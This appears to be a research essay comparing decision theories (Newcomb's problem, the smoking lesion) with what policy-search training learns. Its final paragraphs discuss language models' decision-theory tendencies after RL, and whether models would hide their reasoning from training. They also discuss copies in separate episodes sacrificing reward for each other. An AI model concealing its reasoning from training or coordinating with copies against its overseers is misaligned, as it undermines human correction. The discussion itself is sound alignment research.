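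Sharp thresholds may be rare, because a predictor would usually have to estimate the probabilities by running the policy. This helps the learner if the predictor uses few runs. Suppose the predictor runs the policy three times and fills the box if the policy one-boxes in most of them. The box is then full with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the slope of the agent's income is −5 + 60p(1 − p). A learner that starts above p = 0.09 settles near 0.91 and earns 10.22. With 101 runs, it has to start above about 0.38, and it then settles near 0.62 and earns about 11.8. As the number of runs grows, the required starting point approaches ½, and a learner that starts lower ends up two-boxing.

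### Predictions made before training

Suppose the predictor studied the training code a month before the first run, worked out what the finished agent would do and sealed the box. The agent earns 5(1 − p) per round if the box is empty and 10 + 5(1 − p) if it is full. The slope in p is −5 in both cases, and the response term is zero because no policy the learner deploys can change the contents. Whole-policy search therefore learns to take both boxes. An accurate predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the agent earns 5 per round.

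An updateless agent takes one box if its prior allows for either prediction and it assumes the predictor modelled the agent's decision procedure. If the predictor modelled it accurately, the box is full and the agent earns 10. But the agent's assumption can be wrong. If the predictor had read only the minutes of a planning meeting, it would be hard to argue that the contents of the box depend on how the agent now decides.

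Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and can write the code of its successor. The agent writes a successor that takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both boxes if the predictor examined the causal agent and worked out what it would write. It does this because only the first prediction comes after its decision about the code. A learner that meets both kinds of prediction in training and can tell them apart would similarly learn to take one box if the predictor examined it after training began, and both boxes if the predictor examined it before training and worked out what it would learn.

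The philosopher Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. People disagree about commitments made later. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the example of a predictor that reads the agent's genes. At any time after birth, a causal agent sees no benefit in committing to one-boxing, though one can imagine an earlier point at which it could choose its genes.

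Selection among training procedures can take the predictor's response into account even when the training itself does not. Suppose a developer tries two procedures, and before each run the predictor studies the procedure and seals a new box. The first procedure rewards the agent with the money it collects, so the agent learns to two-box and earns 5. The second does the same but subtracts 6 from the reward if the agent takes both boxes. The agent then learns to one-box, and because the predictor foresees this, the agent collects 10. A developer who compares the money collected keeps the second procedure. Evolution could select genes in the same way if the predictor read them at birth.

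But the problem comes back if the predictor studied the developer before any of these trials and sealed a single box for all of them. The box's contents are then the same for every procedure, so the procedure that produces two-boxers collects 5 more.

| What the predictor examined | Search among policies | Search among training procedures | Updateless agent that takes itself to have been modelled |
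|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed policy | One box | One box | One box |
| The training procedure, before training | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| The developer, before the procedures were compared | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |

A similar problem in abramdemski's post concerns an agent's existence. A creator who wants flowers planted inspects an agent's code and runs the agent only if he predicts that it will plant them. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent and planting lowers its payoff by 3. If training starts after the inspection, every agent that produces data exists, so the recorded payoffs are 10 for not planting and 7 for planting, and the learner stops planting. Policy search would learn to plant only if the creator inspected every candidate policy and the record included a score of zero for each one he refused to run. abramdemski notes that an updateless agent has a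 similar difficulty, because it has to choose its policy before it can infer that it exists.

The search can consistently be called updateless, but only from the start of training onwards. Nothing the developer could deploy after that point changes the box, and two-boxing collects 5 more in every round. Updateless theories also have to fix a moment from which the agent chooses. However, the agent in the right-hand column starts from a prior that is older than its own training, and no amount of extra data would lead the search to that agent's choice.

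### Correlation without response

Decision theorists often use the smoking lesion to argue against evidential decision theory. In this thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Suppose one person in five has the lesion, everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. Smoking is worth 10 and cancer costs 100. If 80% of people with the lesion smoke and 20% of the others do, half of all smokers have the lesion, compared with one in 17 non-smokers. Smokers therefore average −40 and non-smokers −5.9, even though smoking makes each person 10 better off.

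According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, causal and evidential decision theory differ in what they require of the states of the world. Causal decision theory requires states that the act doesn't cause. Having the lesion is such a state, so a causal agent gives it a probability of 20% whether or not it smokes, and therefore smokes. Evidential decision theory requires states that are statistically independent of the act. Having the lesion isn't one, so on the usual account an evidential agent refrains from smoking.

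Whole-policy search learns to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose an agent smokes with probability p in each round and has a 20% chance of the lesion each time. Its average reward is 10p − 20, which rises with p at a slope of +10. The lesion does not influence the search's choice of p, so the measured slope is the causal effect of the policy, as in a randomised trial.

Ordinary value learning can get this wrong if the lesion influences what the agent does. Suppose that in rounds with the lesion, a craving makes the agent smoke half the time whatever it had decided, and the learner records only whether it smoked. At p = 0.5, the rounds in which it smoked average −17.3 and the others −11.1, so a value learner gives up smoking and earns about −19. Comparing deployed policies shows that income is 9p − 19, which favors always smoking and earning −10. The value learner's mistake fits a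 general result in *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018), that a learner that repeats whatever has gone well before follows evidential decision theory.

Defenders of evidential decision theory dispute that it recommends refraining from smoking. Many argue that the lesion affects the choice through a craving, and that someone who has noticed the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from the choice. *Egan and Agents* instead proposes a modified theory. The agent looks for a feature that matters to it and correlates with its act but isn't caused by it, and holds that feature fixed. With the lesion held fixed, smoking is better by 10. But the contents of Newcomb's opaque box also fit this description, and with those held fixed, two-boxing is better by 5.

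The updateless verdict is also in dispute. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* defines the value of a policy as the expected utility on learning that one has that policy. If the lesion shapes people's policies, learning that one's policy is to smoke is bad news, so by this definition an agent should refrain. Other updateless theories evaluate an output by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave it. The paper notes that the aim is often to take one box in Newcomb's problem without refraining in medical cases like this one. Supporters of these theories can argue that the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't, but there is no agreed definition of what counts as a model of someone's reasoning.

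Policy search treats the smoking lesion and a Newcomb box sealed before training the same way. The lesion and the box's contents are both fixed before the search begins, though both may correlate with what the agent ends up doing. The search measures no response in either problem, so it selects smoking in one and taking both boxes in the other. Most updateless theorists also favor smoking, but so does causal decision theory, so this agreement is no evidence that the search is updateless. The two problems together are a better test, because updateless theorists mostly favor smoking and taking one box, whereas the search selects taking both.

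### The training process and the trained policy

So far we have compared an updateless agent with the process that selects a policy, but the policy itself may do no reasoning. In the Newcomb bandit, the policy is a single number, p = 1, and contains nothing about predictors. If the learner is a neural network, many rules fit its training equally well. It might have learned to leave transparent boxes alone, to treat its own choices as evidence, or to pick the policy that is best from its prior. All three rules take one box in Newcomb's problem and earn the same return, so return gives the search no basis for choosing among them.

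Training on more varied problems narrows down which rule the policy could be following. Counterfactual mugging separates the rule about evidence from the rule about the prior, because only the rule about the prior leads the agent to pay. Problems that never occur in training don't affect the average return, so the policy's behaviour on them depends on chance and on how the network generalizes. For example, a policy trained only against a predictor that reads it may also take one box when the prediction was made before training, which is the updateless choice, but only because the network happened to generalize that way.

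Like policy search, an updateless agent separates choosing from acting, and afterwards only follows its chosen mapping. This similarity holds for problems that training covered. On a new problem, an updateless agent whose prior gave that problem some weight already has an answer or can work one out. A trained policy can do this only if the search happened to select a policy that reasons. abramdemski's proposal allows the search to select such a policy, because its policies are programs that can consult a much longer calculation before acting.

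Some evidence suggests that training changes how a model reasons about other problems. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a short research note, reports an experiment with Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6. After reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, in a test with 1,000 samples. It also became more sympathetic to the theory on abstract questions. The result covers only one model's stated opinions, which may not match its choices in an unfamiliar problem.

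Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects a similar tendency in models that learn to pursue reward within the current episode, and argues that they will probably generalise to causal decision theory. If such a model sacrificed reward in one episode, hoping that its copies in other episodes would do the same, training would remove the behaviour, because the sacrifice lowers the reward that reinforces its current actions. The model would also have no reason to hide its decision theory from training, because it doesn't care what happens after the episode.

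This argument assumes that each episode's reward reinforces only that episode's actions. Suppose two copies run in separate episodes, and each can give up 1 to add 2 to the other's reward. Under an ordinary policy gradient, sacrificing has a slope of −1, so training removes it. Whole-policy search evaluates both episodes together, and the slope is +1 because each copy loses 1 and gains 2 when both sacrifice. It would therefore train the habit that Redwood Research expects ordinary training to remove.
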